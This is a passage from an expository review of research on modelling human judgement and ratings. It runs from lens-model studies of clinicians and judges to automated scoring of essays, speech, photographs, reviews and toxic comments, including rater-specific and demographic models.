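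| | Karelaia and Hogarth | Kaufmann and colleagues, uncorrected | Kaufmann and colleagues, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy (rₐ) | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Match between the weights (G) | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Predictability of the outcome (Rₑ) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Fit of the model to the judge (Rₛ) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Model's accuracy (G × Rₑ) | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Much of the difference in accuracy comes from practice. In Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks that gave judges no chance to learn, the judges' average accuracy was 0.44. In both analyses, a weighted sum fits the average judge well, and the model of the judge is on average more accurate than the judge.

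The correction works like the one for the noise ceiling, so it requires the reliability of the measurements. Many studies did not report this, so Kaufmann and colleagues filled the gaps with an average of 0.73 from earlier research for medicine and an assumed 0.90 for psychology and education. The correction raises the fit to medical judges from 0.81 to 0.96, but the fit to judges in psychology only from 0.79 to 0.83. Most of this difference comes from the assumed reliabilities, so it does not show that doctors come closer than psychologists to adding up the cues.

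Kaufmann and colleagues also report that the correction raises the model's advantage over the judge from 0.07 to 0.23. The larger figure is the model's corrected accuracy, 0.62, minus the judge's uncorrected accuracy, 0.39. If we subtract the judge's corrected accuracy instead, the advantage is 0.17. Even this may be too high, because the correction also raises G, which compares two sets of fitted predictions that already contain little of the judge's random error.

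Karelaia and Hogarth found some evidence of what happens when Hoffman's conditions fail. C averaged 0.03 in tasks where the researcher supplied the cue values, and 0.13 in tasks where the judges had to find or estimate them. Karelaia and Hogarth take this to mean that the judges were using information missing from the researchers' models. The difference may be partly artificial, since many experimental papers gave no value for C and Karelaia and Hogarth counted those as zero.

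They also found that 62 percent of the laboratory tasks used uncorrelated cues, while none of the field studies did. Uncorrelated cues make a judge's weights easy to estimate. When cues are correlated, a person can rely on one cue for some cases and another for the rest. A regression that estimates a single set of weights for all cases will not detect this switching.

### Crude weights do almost as well

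A weighted sum can fit well for reasons that have little to do with the judge. Goldberg had compared each clinician with a model of that clinician. Dawes pointed out that the model also needs to be compared with a weighted sum whose weights come from elsewhere. If a judge follows sound principles but applies them erratically, weights taken from the judge should predict better than weights picked at random.

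Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had made this comparison in 1974. They scaled all the cues alike and decided in advance whether each should count for or against the outcome. They drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each of five tasks. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows average correlations with the outcome.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
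|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, predicted at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, predicted at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of an ellipse, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

On the whole, random weights did as well as weights taken from the judges, and equal weights did better in every task. The models' success therefore doesn't show that they captured anything about the judges' policies beyond the direction in which each cue counts.

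Weighted sums with quite different weights give similar results. If two uncorrelated cues X and Y have the same spread, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, although they reverse the cues' order of importance. If the cues correlate at 0.5, the two sums correlate at 0.93. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum" because moving away from the best weights hardly lowers accuracy.

Weighted sums can also approximate rules of a different form. In the last task in the table, the experimenters assigned each ellipse a value using the formula ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are its size, shape and shade of grey. The effect of size under this formula depends on shape and shade, yet an equally weighted sum of the three measurements correlated with it at 0.97. If a judge had followed the formula exactly, a weighted sum would have explained about 94 percent of the variance in the verdicts, and a researcher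 could easily have reported that the judge adds up the cues.

Dawes's condition for such approximations is the one Kitch and Shah assumed: a higher score on a cue never counts against the case. Their theorems show that this condition does not guarantee a good fit, but many ordinary judging tasks seem to resemble the ellipses more than those worst cases. In such tasks, we should expect a high Rₛ under almost any account of the judge's reasoning, so it is weak evidence for any particular account.

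The researcher's choice of scale also matters. Dawes knew of one published exception to the rule that models are more accurate than their judges. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and 77 percent of the officers were more accurate than their models. Several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled them and fitted the models again, 72 percent of the models were more accurate than the officers they modeled.

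The objection applies more to the fit as evidence than to the weights. A large enough sample can show which of two sets of weights the judge's verdicts follow, even when both predict almost equally well. Goldberg's study had 861 ratings, so if the cues had been uncorrelated, the typical sampling error of a weight would have been about 0.02, small enough to distinguish X + 2Y from 2X + Y easily. The real errors are larger because the MMPI scales overlap. In small studies the weights are much less certain, and Dawes advises using at least 15 or 20 cases per cue before preferring fitted weights to equal ones, even for prediction.

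### Non-linear judgement in the same data

In *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995), Yoav Ganzach reanalyzed the ratings of Meehl's 29 clinicians and reported that several models with a non-linear term fitted them better than a weighted sum. The added term is scatter, which measures how far a patient's scores spread around that patient's average. Suppose one patient has two moderate scores, and another has one very high score and one low score with the same average. A clinician who adds up equally weighted scores rates the two patients alike, but one who attends mainly to the worst sign rates the second patient as more disturbed. A model of the second clinician therefore gives scatter a positive weight.

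Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, found a clearly positive weight on scatter for 25 of the 29 clinicians. The other four were trainees. The average weight was 0.16 among the 13 staff psychologists and 0.11 among the 16 trainees. But the two groups weighted the individual scales similarly and were equally accurate. Ganzach suggests that clinical training directs attention towards signs of illness.

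Adding scatter raised the explained variance by only about one percentage point, from an average of roughly 57 percent to 58. Both sides can therefore cite these data. The weighted sum predicts the ratings almost as well without scatter, as Dawes would expect. But almost every clinician departed from the weighted sum in the same direction, and a researcher who looked only at the fit would have missed a difference between experts and novices.

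The finding doesn't show which rule the clinicians used. Scatter would also get a positive weight if they added up a separate contribution from each scale but counted increases more heavily at its upper end, so that a rise from 80 to 90 mattered more than one from 50 to 60. Ganzach prefers the explanation in which scores affect each other's weights, mainly because it is simpler and fits other research.

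Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, tested whether the non-linear part of the ratings helped predict the diagnosis. He measured scatter separately among the scales linked to psychosis and those linked to neurosis. Adding both measures to the best known weighted sum for this task raised its correlation with the diagnosis from 0.44 to 0.46 in Meehl's data, and from 0.41 to 0.45 in a second set of patients. In each case he had fitted the model to the other set. Clinicians who gave more weight to scatter among the psychosis scales tended to have a higher C (correlation 0.57). So the small C in Goldberg's results seems to reflect real skill in reading patterns. Ganzach notes that this may apply only to psychiatric diagnosis, where one strong symptom of psychosis was enough for the diagnosis at the time.

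Such effects are hard to detect in one person's ratings because random error obscures them. A later article, *Nonlinear Models of Clinical Judgment: Communal Nonlinearity and Nonlinear Accuracy*, therefore estimates the non-linear tendencies that a community of judges shares.

### Simple ordered rules

Other psychologists doubt that busy judges weigh every cue. Mandeep Dhami studied bail decisions in two courts for *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003) and found that a rule called the matching heuristic predicted the decisions better than a more complex model based on the principles of due process. The judges seemed to rely on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided. Dhami calls this "passing the buck", because those earlier decisions had no significant relation to the characteristics of the case.

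Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, describe how to fit the matching heuristic:

1. Give every cue two possible values, and find the value with the larger share of punitive decisions. This is the cue's critical value.
2. Put the cues in order of that share, with the largest first.
3. For each case, go through the first k cues in order. If one has its critical value, stop and predict a punitive decision. If none does, predict a lenient one.
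4. Choose the k that gives the most correct predictions.

For bail, the fitted rule might be to refuse if the prosecution opposed bail, otherwise to refuse if the previous bench had refused, and otherwise to grant it. This rule refuses bail whenever at least one of the two conditions holds, so the order of the checks doesn't affect the verdict. A weighted sum that gives one point for each condition and refuses bail at one point or more would produce the same verdict in every case. The two descriptions differ only in how much the bail judge has to read. When a heuristic like this predicts better than a weighted model, the weighted model must have used other weights or another threshold, or included cues that the heuristic ignores.

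Which model does better also depends on how researchers set up the comparison. Arndt Bröder objected that in the work of Dhami and her colleague Peter Ayton, the heuristic had an extra adjustable number, which gave it an unfair advantage. Leiser and Schatzberg took this into account when they compared the two kinds of model on 639 cases from two traffic judges in Israel, testing each model on cases that they had not used to fit it. They did not reproduce Dhami's finding that the heuristic was better, though it fitted nearly as well as the weighted model while using only a fraction of the cues. The studies concern different decisions in different countries, so both results could be right. Leiser and Schatzberg also had to combine fines, licence suspensions and prison terms into a single measure of punishment, and they gave the three equal weight because they could not tell how the judges weighted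 them.

Laboratory researchers can learn more from such a comparison by choosing cases on which the rival rules give different answers. Leiser and Schatzberg describe experiments of this kind on a related rule, which chooses between two items by the first cue on which they differ. In one, by Michael Lee and Tarrant Cummins, some people seemed to follow such a rule and others to use all the information. But with three yes-or-no cues, a weighted sum with weights of 4, 2 and 1 always makes the same choice as the ordered rule, because the first cue outweighs the other two together. To tell the two rules apart, researchers need data besides the choices, such as which cues people look up and how long they take to answer.

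## Models trained on collected ratings of essays, speech, pictures and text

Most people who build scoring models start with thousands of ratings that markers, listeners or users have already given. Unlike laboratory researchers, they cannot choose the cases or limit what the judge sees. The raters responded to a whole essay or recording, and usually nobody wrote down which features they paid attention to.

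### Essays

Ellis Page, who began developing essay-marking software in the 1960s, called the qualities that a marker values "trins", short for intrinsic variables, and the measurable features that stand in for them "proxes", short for approximations. Aptness of word choice, for example, is a trin. Early computers could not measure it, but they could count the words in an essay that were not on a list of common words, and that count is a prox. Essay length is another prox, since raters tend to give longer essays higher scores.

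Education Week (1995) described a test of Page's program on 1,314 essays from an exam that 33 American states used to license teachers. At least two people had rated each essay. The researchers tuned the program on 1,014 essays and kept the other 300 to check its predictions. The goal was to measure trins, which are intrinsic qualities such as word choice, through proxes, which are measurable features that stand in for them. Page said that "the proxes do a good job, and we're getting closer". But agreement with the raters rises both when a program measures word choice better and when it finds a prox that correlates more strongly with the ratings.

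Current engines use many more features. ETS's e-rater measures grammar, vocabulary, spelling and organisation, and its c-rater scores short answers. According to Casabianca and colleagues, ETS fitted a separate model to each question on its English test, with the first human rater's scores as the target. On the picture-description task, which raters scored from 0 to 2, two raters' scores correlated at 0.82. After correction for rater error, c-rater's scores correlated with the raters' shared view at 0.99, which implies a correlation of about 0.90 with a single rater. c-rater leaves only about 1.4 percent of the variance in that shared view unexplained, so any criterion it ignores must either matter very little or correlate with the features it measures, though these figures don't show which.

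A picture description worth two points is an easy case for automatic scoring. For university assignments, *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. A good result at one university is therefore weak evidence about another, because markers may value different things or students may write differently. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) treats the scoring methods with the highest kappas as the most accurate, assuming that human grades are a reliable ground truth, but warns that an automatic grader could perpetuate any bias in those grades.

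A model can learn little about separate criteria from a single overall score. *ICLE++* (2026) describes essays that people scored both overall and by trait. One sample essay got 4 for keeping to the topic, 3.5 each for cohesion and technical quality, 3 for organisation and 2.5 for developing its ideas. Nobody could tell from its low overall score that its vocabulary and sentence structure were good. Training on trait scores helps, but each trait score is still a judgement that a model could predict from a proxy, such as predicting cohesion by counting words like "however".

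### Speech and pictures

Engineers who build synthetic voices or remove noise from recordings ask listeners to rate the results, usually from 1 to 5. The average rating is called the mean opinion score (MOS). Because listening tests are slow and expensive, researchers train models to predict the score from the sound alone. A regular competition, the VoiceMOS Challenge, compares these models.

*The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round. One task used the output of six speech-enhancement programs on 840 recordings in nine languages, with about eight ratings for each result. The best model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the mean ratings. Listeners also compared two programs' versions of the same recording on a scale from −3 to +3, and the best rank correlation for these comparisons was only 0.49. One likely reason is that some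 of the original recordings were much noisier than others. A model can predict much of the variation in ratings by detecting that noise, but this doesn't help it compare two versions of the same recording.

The winning systems are hard to interpret. One of the two leading systems in this task combined 29 scores, 27 of them from existing quality predictors. Huang and colleagues say such complexity may have drawbacks, including reduced interpretability.

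Engineers mostly want to know which of two systems is better, and a predictor can get this wrong even when its scores correlate highly with human scores. Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences*, tested six predictors on 23 speech-enhancement systems. For each pair of systems, they checked whether the predicted and human scores agreed on which was better, or on whether the gap was too small to matter (0.125 points or less). The best single predictor had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the human scores but reached a different conclusion for about 23 percent of the pairs. Some of these errors are presumably mild, such as naming a winner where the listeners had a tie. Averaging several predictors helped only a little, and even the best combination, chosen after the results were known, was wrong for about 17 percent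 of the pairs.

*NIMA* (Talebi and Milanfar, 2017), a well-known early model for pictures, predicts the full distribution of ratings a photograph will receive. Talebi and Milanfar used about 255,000 photographs from an online contest site, each rated from 1 to 10 by some 200 amateur photographers. They took a neural network that could already recognise objects and replaced its last layer with ten outputs, one for the predicted share of each rating. Training minimised a squared version of the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual distributions. On held-out photographs, the model predicted the average rating fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and actual means, but it predicted disagreement among raters poorly, with a correlation of only 0.23 between predicted and actual standard deviations.

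Missing context may be part of the reason. Photographers had submitted each picture to a contest with a theme. Raters who knew the theme may have marked down pictures that didn't fit it, while the network received only the picture.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores* (2025) applies the same idea to DeQA-Score, a language model that accepts images. Researchers who train such models often convert each mean rating into one of a few levels, so two pictures of almost equal quality can get different labels. DeQA-Score instead learns from a bell curve spread across the levels, and its predicted distributions are reportedly close to those of human raters. Matching the distribution is harder than matching the mean, but the spread of ratings still doesn't identify the criteria on which people differ.

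### The same recording among better ones

A rating also depends on the other items in the test. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) took recordings from an earlier listening test of 187 speech systems and ran four new tests, one each for the top 50, 25, 12 and 6 percent of the systems. The smallest test had 11 systems, five of which were natural human speech. In the original test, no recording from these 11 systems had received a 1, the lowest rating. In the new test, listeners gave many 1s, and the worst system's mean rating fell by 1.28 points.

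Listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever they are rating, so they rate a slightly artificial voice higher among crude voices than among near-perfect ones. They adjust only partly, since the ratings in the new tests still leaned towards the top. The range of voices may not explain the whole drop. The new tests also had new listeners, and Cooper and Yamagishi had selected the systems for their high original scores, some of which were probably due to luck. They suspect that the original ranking of the system with the largest drop was unreliable.

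The listeners may have used the same criteria in every test, but a given fault lowered their ratings by different amounts. A regression fitted to the smallest test would therefore tend to give each fault a larger weight than one fitted to the original test, even if listeners cared no more about the fault.

A predictor that receives one recording at a time has no information about the other recordings in the test. It has to give a recording the same score in both tests, so when listeners rate that recording differently, it must be wrong in at least one of them. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024*, measured this error by telling teams to train on the original ratings and scoring their predictions against the new ones. On the top quarter of the systems, a standard model's typical error was about one point, and its rank correlation was 0.75. On the top 12 percent,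 the correlation fell to 0.61. The best team's correlation was about 0.95 on both sets, with errors of about 0.2 points, so a good model can still predict ratings accurately over a narrower range of quality.

### Criteria that a language model proposes

Developers of a new AI product, such as a travel planner, may have a few dozen ratings from users and little idea of what lies behind them. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, propose a method that turns fewer than 100 such ratings into a short list of named criteria with weights:

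1. A language model proposes ways of scoring the product's output. By default it makes 17: ten single criteria, five detailed rubrics and two LLM judges that the program tunes on the ratings.
2. A search program pools these with 48 existing measures and keeps the 30 that seem most relevant to the task.
3. A regression weights the 30 measures by how well they predict the ratings, keeps the five with the largest weights, and weights those again. The program then drops any of the language model's own measures that got a negative weight.
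4. The program writes a report that lists the measures and their weights.

The regression in the third step is called partial least squares. After putting all the measures on the same scale, it looks for the weighted sum that has the largest covariance with the ratings, subject to the squared weights adding up to 1. In the version that Ryan and colleagues describe, each weight turns out to be proportional to the measure's own correlation with the ratings:

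wⱼ = rⱼ / √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₖ²)

Measures that correlate with the ratings at 0.4, 0.3 and 0 get weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0. These weights are fairly stable even with few ratings, because the method does not estimate how the measures correlate with each other. For the same reason, it cannot separate a criterion from a proxy. If users like clear product descriptions and the clear ones are also short, clarity and brevity both get a positive weight, even if no user cares about length.

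Ryan and colleagues report agreement as Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table compares their method with the best alternative on each task, using Qwen3-32B wherever a method needs a language model.

| Task | Best alternative | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.334 | 0.342 |
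| Product descriptions | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code suggestions | 0.138 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.353 | 0.365 |

They report that the largest gain was 33.4 percent, for product descriptions, although the two values in the table imply about 40 percent. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.382 would mean the method orders about 69 percent of pairs correctly. The gain was small on the other tasks. With a different language model, GPT-4o-mini, the tau for travel plans was −0.03, while simply asking that model for a rating gave 0.20. The dataset had only 72 travel plans, so both figures are very uncertain.

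Ryan and colleagues also tested how the measures respond to changes in the text, which is better evidence than another correlation. They had a language model make outputs worse on purpose, and the measures gave the worse version a lower score in 81 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. When they reworded or reordered outputs in ways meant to preserve quality, the scores changed less than a random baseline. But a language model produced the worse versions, and a language model also proposed many of the measures. Nobody asked the users to rate the altered texts, so the result may show only that the alterations and the measures reflect the same idea of quality.

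It is also hard to tell from the ratings how many criteria users have. In tests on the product descriptions, tau was between 0.46 and 0.50 whether the method kept 3, 5, 10 or 20 measures. Ryan and colleagues recommend that experts in the field check the list and remove measures that correlate with the ratings by accident. They found that about 80 ratings were enough for the method to reach its usual accuracy in predicting ratings.

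### Hotels and peer review

Hotel guests and peer reviewers often rate several criteria separately, so researchers don't have to guess the criteria. Kitch and Shah applied their method for increasing functions to Tripadvisor reviews in which guests had rated the stay overall as well as its value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality. They trained on four-fifths of 332,349 reviews from 2019 and tested on the rest.

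The method's mean squared error was 0.217, compared with 0.245 for linear regression. No increasing function of the six ratings could have had an error below about 0.204 on the test reviews, because guests who gave the same six ratings often gave different overall ratings. The new method's error above that minimum was 69 percent smaller than linear regression's. The choice of method therefore makes little difference when predicting the next guest's rating, but a large one when estimating how guests on average combine the criteria.

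The fitted function has diminishing returns, which a weighted sum cannot represent. With the other ratings at three stars, raising service from one star to two made a large difference, and raising it from four to five made almost none. However, each guest gave the six ratings at the same time as the overall rating. A guest who loved the hotel may have given five stars for everything without thinking about each item, in which case the overall impression produced the six ratings.

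Kitch and Shah also studied 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers rated soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall score of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Kitch and Shah measured how informative each rating was by its Shapley value, which is how much adding that rating to the model reduced the prediction error, averaged over every order in which the three could be added. Contribution accounted for 47 percent of the total reduction, followed by soundness and then presentation.

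These are shares of predictive power. If reviewers who find a paper unsound also tend to mark down its contribution, the two ratings contain some of the same information and the predictive power is divided between them, whichever one the reviewer acted on. The finding that reviewers don't use a weighted sum is better supported. An extra point on one criterion added about 0.4 to the overall score when the other two ratings were 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. The linear model also had a larger error on held-out reviews than any other version Kitch and Shah tried.

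They then estimated what would happen if all reviewers combined the criteria alike. They replaced each overall score with the one that the fitted function gives for that reviewer's own three ratings. Nearly 16 percent of the accept-or-reject decisions changed, or about 3,000 papers. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The conference accepts the papers with the highest average scores, up to the actual acceptance rate of 29 percent. In reality, senior reviewers called area chairs make the decisions.
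- Reviewers would give the same three ratings as before.
- The whole gap between a reviewer's score and the fitted score comes from an unusual way of combining the criteria.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. Kitch and Shah acknowledge that a reviewer may have a good reason for the gap, such as a consideration that none of the three ratings covers. Rounding also contributes, because reviewers could give only even numbers while the fitted score can fall between them. A reviewer who agreed completely with the fitted function could still differ from it by up to a point. The median gap was only about 0.8 points, but small gaps can change many decisions because so many papers lie close to the cutoff. Under the same acceptance rule, about 30 percent of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer moved one step on the scale.

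The same method can compare the criteria of people and LLM judges. Kitch and Shah fitted separate functions to the reviews that people, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 gave ICLR 2024 papers. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4o's function typically differed from the human one by about 1 point and Llama 3.1's by about 2.3. This comparison covers only how people and models combine the three ratings into an overall score. GPT-4o could combine them much as people do and still disagree with them about which papers are sound.

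### Testing on similar items

Most of these results come from test items that closely resemble the training items. On such items, a proxy can predict the ratings as well as the judge's own criterion can, as length did for the invented marker. Two of the studies also included test items that were less like the training items.

Talebi and Milanfar trained one version of their network on 3,000 pictures that other researchers made by distorting 25 originals, for example with blur or heavy compression. On held-out pictures from this set, the correlation between its predictions and the mean ratings was 0.83. It was 0.18 on photographs from mobile phones and 0.10 on the contest photographs. The contest result is hard to interpret because people use different criteria to judge beauty than to judge distortion. The phone photographs are a fairer test, since their raters were also judging picture quality,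 but the network may have failed there because the faults were new to it rather than because it relied on proxies.

Kusunoki and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison on a small dataset with five speech systems. Before further training, the predictor Distill-MOS agreed with listeners on 49 percent of the pairs of systems. They trained it further on 300 rated recordings. Agreement rose to 99 percent when these could include the systems and speakers in the comparison, but was 44 percent when they came from other systems and speakers. For a second predictor, SCOREQ, the figures were 98 and 86 percent. The ratings came from the same listening test in both cases, so a change in the listeners' criteria cannot explain the difference. Distill-MOS could have learned how listeners rate the characteristic sound of each system without learning what they dislike about it.

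## Adding information about the rater and the situation

The network that predicted contest photographs' ratings never received the contest themes, and its errors don't show how much the themes mattered to the raters. To find out, researchers can fit the same model with and without the missing variable and compare the predictions on held-back cases. The variables they might add are of three kinds:

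- facts of the case that the judge saw, such as a contest's theme or whether a chatbot's answer cites its sources
- characteristics of the rater, such as age, politics or earlier ratings
- circumstances of the rating, such as the time of day, the order of the items or the conversation before a comment

### Three ways to add a variable

The simplest way is to treat the variable as another input. In a weighted sum it gets its own weight:

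predicted rating = b₀ + b₁ × (rude words) + b₂ × (rater's age)

A language model can take the same information as text, such as a line describing the rater as a woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree. In the weighted sum, b₂ shifts all of an older rater's ratings by the same amount. If age matters for some comments and not others, that model needs a more flexible form.

Another way is to learn separate terms for each rater:

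predicted rating = b₀ + u + (b₁ + v) × (rude words)

Here u is how much higher or lower this rater's scores tend to be, and v is how much more or less than average the rater minds rude words. The researcher only has to know which ratings came from the same person. But the model needs several ratings from each person, and it has no u or v for a new rater.

Researchers can also predict each rater's verdict separately, then combine the predictions into an average, a majority vote or a distribution. The model's user can then decide whose verdicts should count.

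### Jury learning

Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed this last approach for toxic comments. They used 107,620 social-media comments, each with toxicity ratings from 0 to 4 by five people out of a pool of about 17,000. Their neural network, adapted from systems that recommend films, combines representations of the comment, the individual rater and the groups to which the rater belongs. It classifies a new comment in three steps:

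1. A moderator chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six men and six women.
2. The program draws raters from the dataset who fit that description, predicts each one's rating of the comment and averages the predictions.
3. It repeats this with many juries and takes the median of their averages.

A standard model that used only the text had an average error of 0.90 points when predicting individual ratings of comments held back from training. The new network's average error was 0.81 points with group information and 0.61 with both group and individual information, so most of the improvement came from knowing the individual. The text-only model was also much less accurate for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83). The network with both kinds of information had errors of 0.65 for Black raters and 0.62 for Asian raters.

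When 18 moderators of online communities composed juries, their choices changed 14 percent of the classifications. This figure shows how much the results depend on whose verdicts a developer chooses to model, not how accurate the model is. A developer cannot make that choice by improving the model's fit.

### LLM-Rubric

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, added both facts of the case and terms for each rater. Their annotators read or held conversations with chatbots that gave technical help with Microsoft's Azure software. They rated overall user satisfaction from 1 to 4 and answered eight narrower questions, about naturalness, use of sources, citations (three questions), redundancy, conciseness and efficiency. The method predicts an annotator's satisfaction rating as follows:

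1. A language model, GPT-3.5, reads the dialogue and answers each of the nine questions separately. The program records the probability of every possible answer.
2. A small neural network takes all these probabilities and predicts how a particular annotator would answer. Its weights are the sum of a set shared by everyone and an adjustment for that annotator. Hashemi and colleagues call this step calibration.
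3. The network first learns to predict the answers to all nine questions, then concentrates on satisfaction.
4. The final prediction is the average of the four possible scores, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

The training data were 741 sets of ratings by 24 annotators, covering 250 dialogues in which a language model played the user. For the final test, 13 of the annotators held 223 conversations themselves and rated them. The table shows the error and the correlation with the annotators' satisfaction ratings at each step. The figures for simulated users come from dialogues held back from training.

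| Method | RMSE, simulated users | Correlation, simulated users | RMSE, real users | Correlation, real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's most probable satisfaction score | 0.984 | 0.153 | 1.186 | 0.106 |
| GPT-3.5's average satisfaction score | 0.856 | 0.182 | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| The same question, calibrated for each annotator | 0.801 | 0.198 | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| All nine questions, calibrated for each annotator | 0.396 | 0.401 | 0.422 | 0.350 |

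Giving every dialogue the average score has an RMSE of 0.82. GPT-3.5 alone did worse than that, and calibrating its satisfaction score barely helped. With the eight additional criteria, the method performed more than twice as well as the uncalibrated model on both measures. Part of that improvement comes from calibration, and the difference between the last two rows is the effect of the criteria. When Hashemi and colleagues kept all nine questions but used the same weights for every annotator, the RMSE on real users rose from 0.422 to 0.601 and the correlation fell to 0.198.

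The size of the gain is hard to judge because the two measures are inconsistent. If predicting a constant gives an RMSE of 0.82 and the model's RMSE is 0.396, the model explains about three-quarters of the variance, and its correlation with the ratings should be at least 0.87. The reported correlation is 0.401, which corresponds to 16 percent of the variance. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than either set of figures.

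Hashemi and colleagues also gave the network each annotator's own answers to the eight narrower questions, which raised the correlation on real users to 0.717 with personal weights for each annotator. The correlation was 0.582 with the same weights for everyone, and 0.650 when they added only a correction for how each annotator uses the scale from 1 to 4. So about half of the benefit of personal weights came from differences in how annotators use the scale, such as one annotator's reluctance to give a 4. The other half may reflect real differences in how they combine the criteria.

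### Demographic data and offensive language

The evidence is mixed on whether a rater's demographic characteristics help to predict ratings of offensive text. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) found a clear gain from giving a language model a description of the rater along with the comment. They used the same dataset as Gordon and colleagues. Some descriptions included the rater's survey answers, such as whether the rater had been a target of toxic comments.

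| Information about the rater | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Identification number | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

A rater's race, the kinds of social media they use, and whether they consider toxic posts a problem were together as useful as the full demographic description. But fewer than 9 percent of the combined demographic and survey profiles belonged to more than one rater, so the model could have learned the habits of particular people without learning anything about their groups.

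In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tested this explanation. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B on about 147,000 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment by 2,614 people. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), the rater's identification number, or both. Demographics improved predictions a little, and the identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference.

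They then separated raters with a unique combination of characteristics from raters who shared theirs with others. Demographics helped most with the unique raters and gave no consistent gain for the others, as we would expect if the model used the description to identify individual raters. In a second test, none of the raters had appeared in the training data, so identifying them could not help. Demographics then gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

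An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) started with a model of toxicity ratings that had a separate output layer for each of 5,002 raters. They then added layers shared by raters of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. None of these additions improved the predictions significantly, and layers for randomly shuffled groups did about as well as layers for the real ones.

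The studies tested partly different things. Fleisig and colleagues compared a model given demographics with one given no information about the rater, while the 2023 experiment added demographics to a model that had already learned from each rater's own ratings. Age could help in the first comparison and add nothing in the second. But this difference doesn't explain the failure with new raters in the 2025 study. That failure suggests that any general effect of these four characteristics is small.

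Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, estimated its size in three datasets. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation among ratings of the same text. They argue that such a small effect is easier to detect in averages. If a model predicts the average rating of n people, then

expected squared error = model's error + σ²/n

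where σ² is the variance of the individual quirks that demographics cannot explain. Suppose σ² is 0.20 and demographics reduce the model's error from 0.02 to 0.01. For one rater, the total falls from 0.22 to 0.21, an improvement of about 5 percent. For the average of 50 raters, it falls from 0.024 to 0.014, or about 42 percent.

Wang and colleagues' results follow this pattern. When they prompted language models without further training, adding the raters' demographics left accuracy on individual verdicts at about 59 percent but reduced the squared error for the average verdict on a text from 0.191 to as little as 0.128. Some of this reduction may be an artefact. The models answered yes or no, and without information about the raters, a model's answers to the same text will tend to vary little, so their average will tend to be close to 0 or 1. When Wang and colleagues checked only whether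 the average fell on the correct side of the cutoff between yes and no, demographics raised accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Group effects may also be hard to find because they depend on the text. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), raters outside the group that a comment targeted gave lower toxicity ratings than members when the target was Asian people, but higher ratings when it was Black people, LGBTQ+ people or women. A single weight for membership would average these opposite effects. Characteristics can also matter in combination. *Who and What?* (2026) found no single characteristic that still predicted ratings once the analysis included features of the text. In one dataset, however, older raters gave lower ratings than younger ones if they were conservative, but higher ratings if they were liberal.

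A model designed to look for such combinations may therefore do better. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) built a network that sends each case to different subnetworks depending on the rater's characteristics. It predicted toxicity ratings with lower error than every competing model in all demographic groups. On ratings of chatbot safety, where demographics predicted little, it did worse than a language model. The competing models also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the demographic data.

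### The 2025 shared task on disagreement

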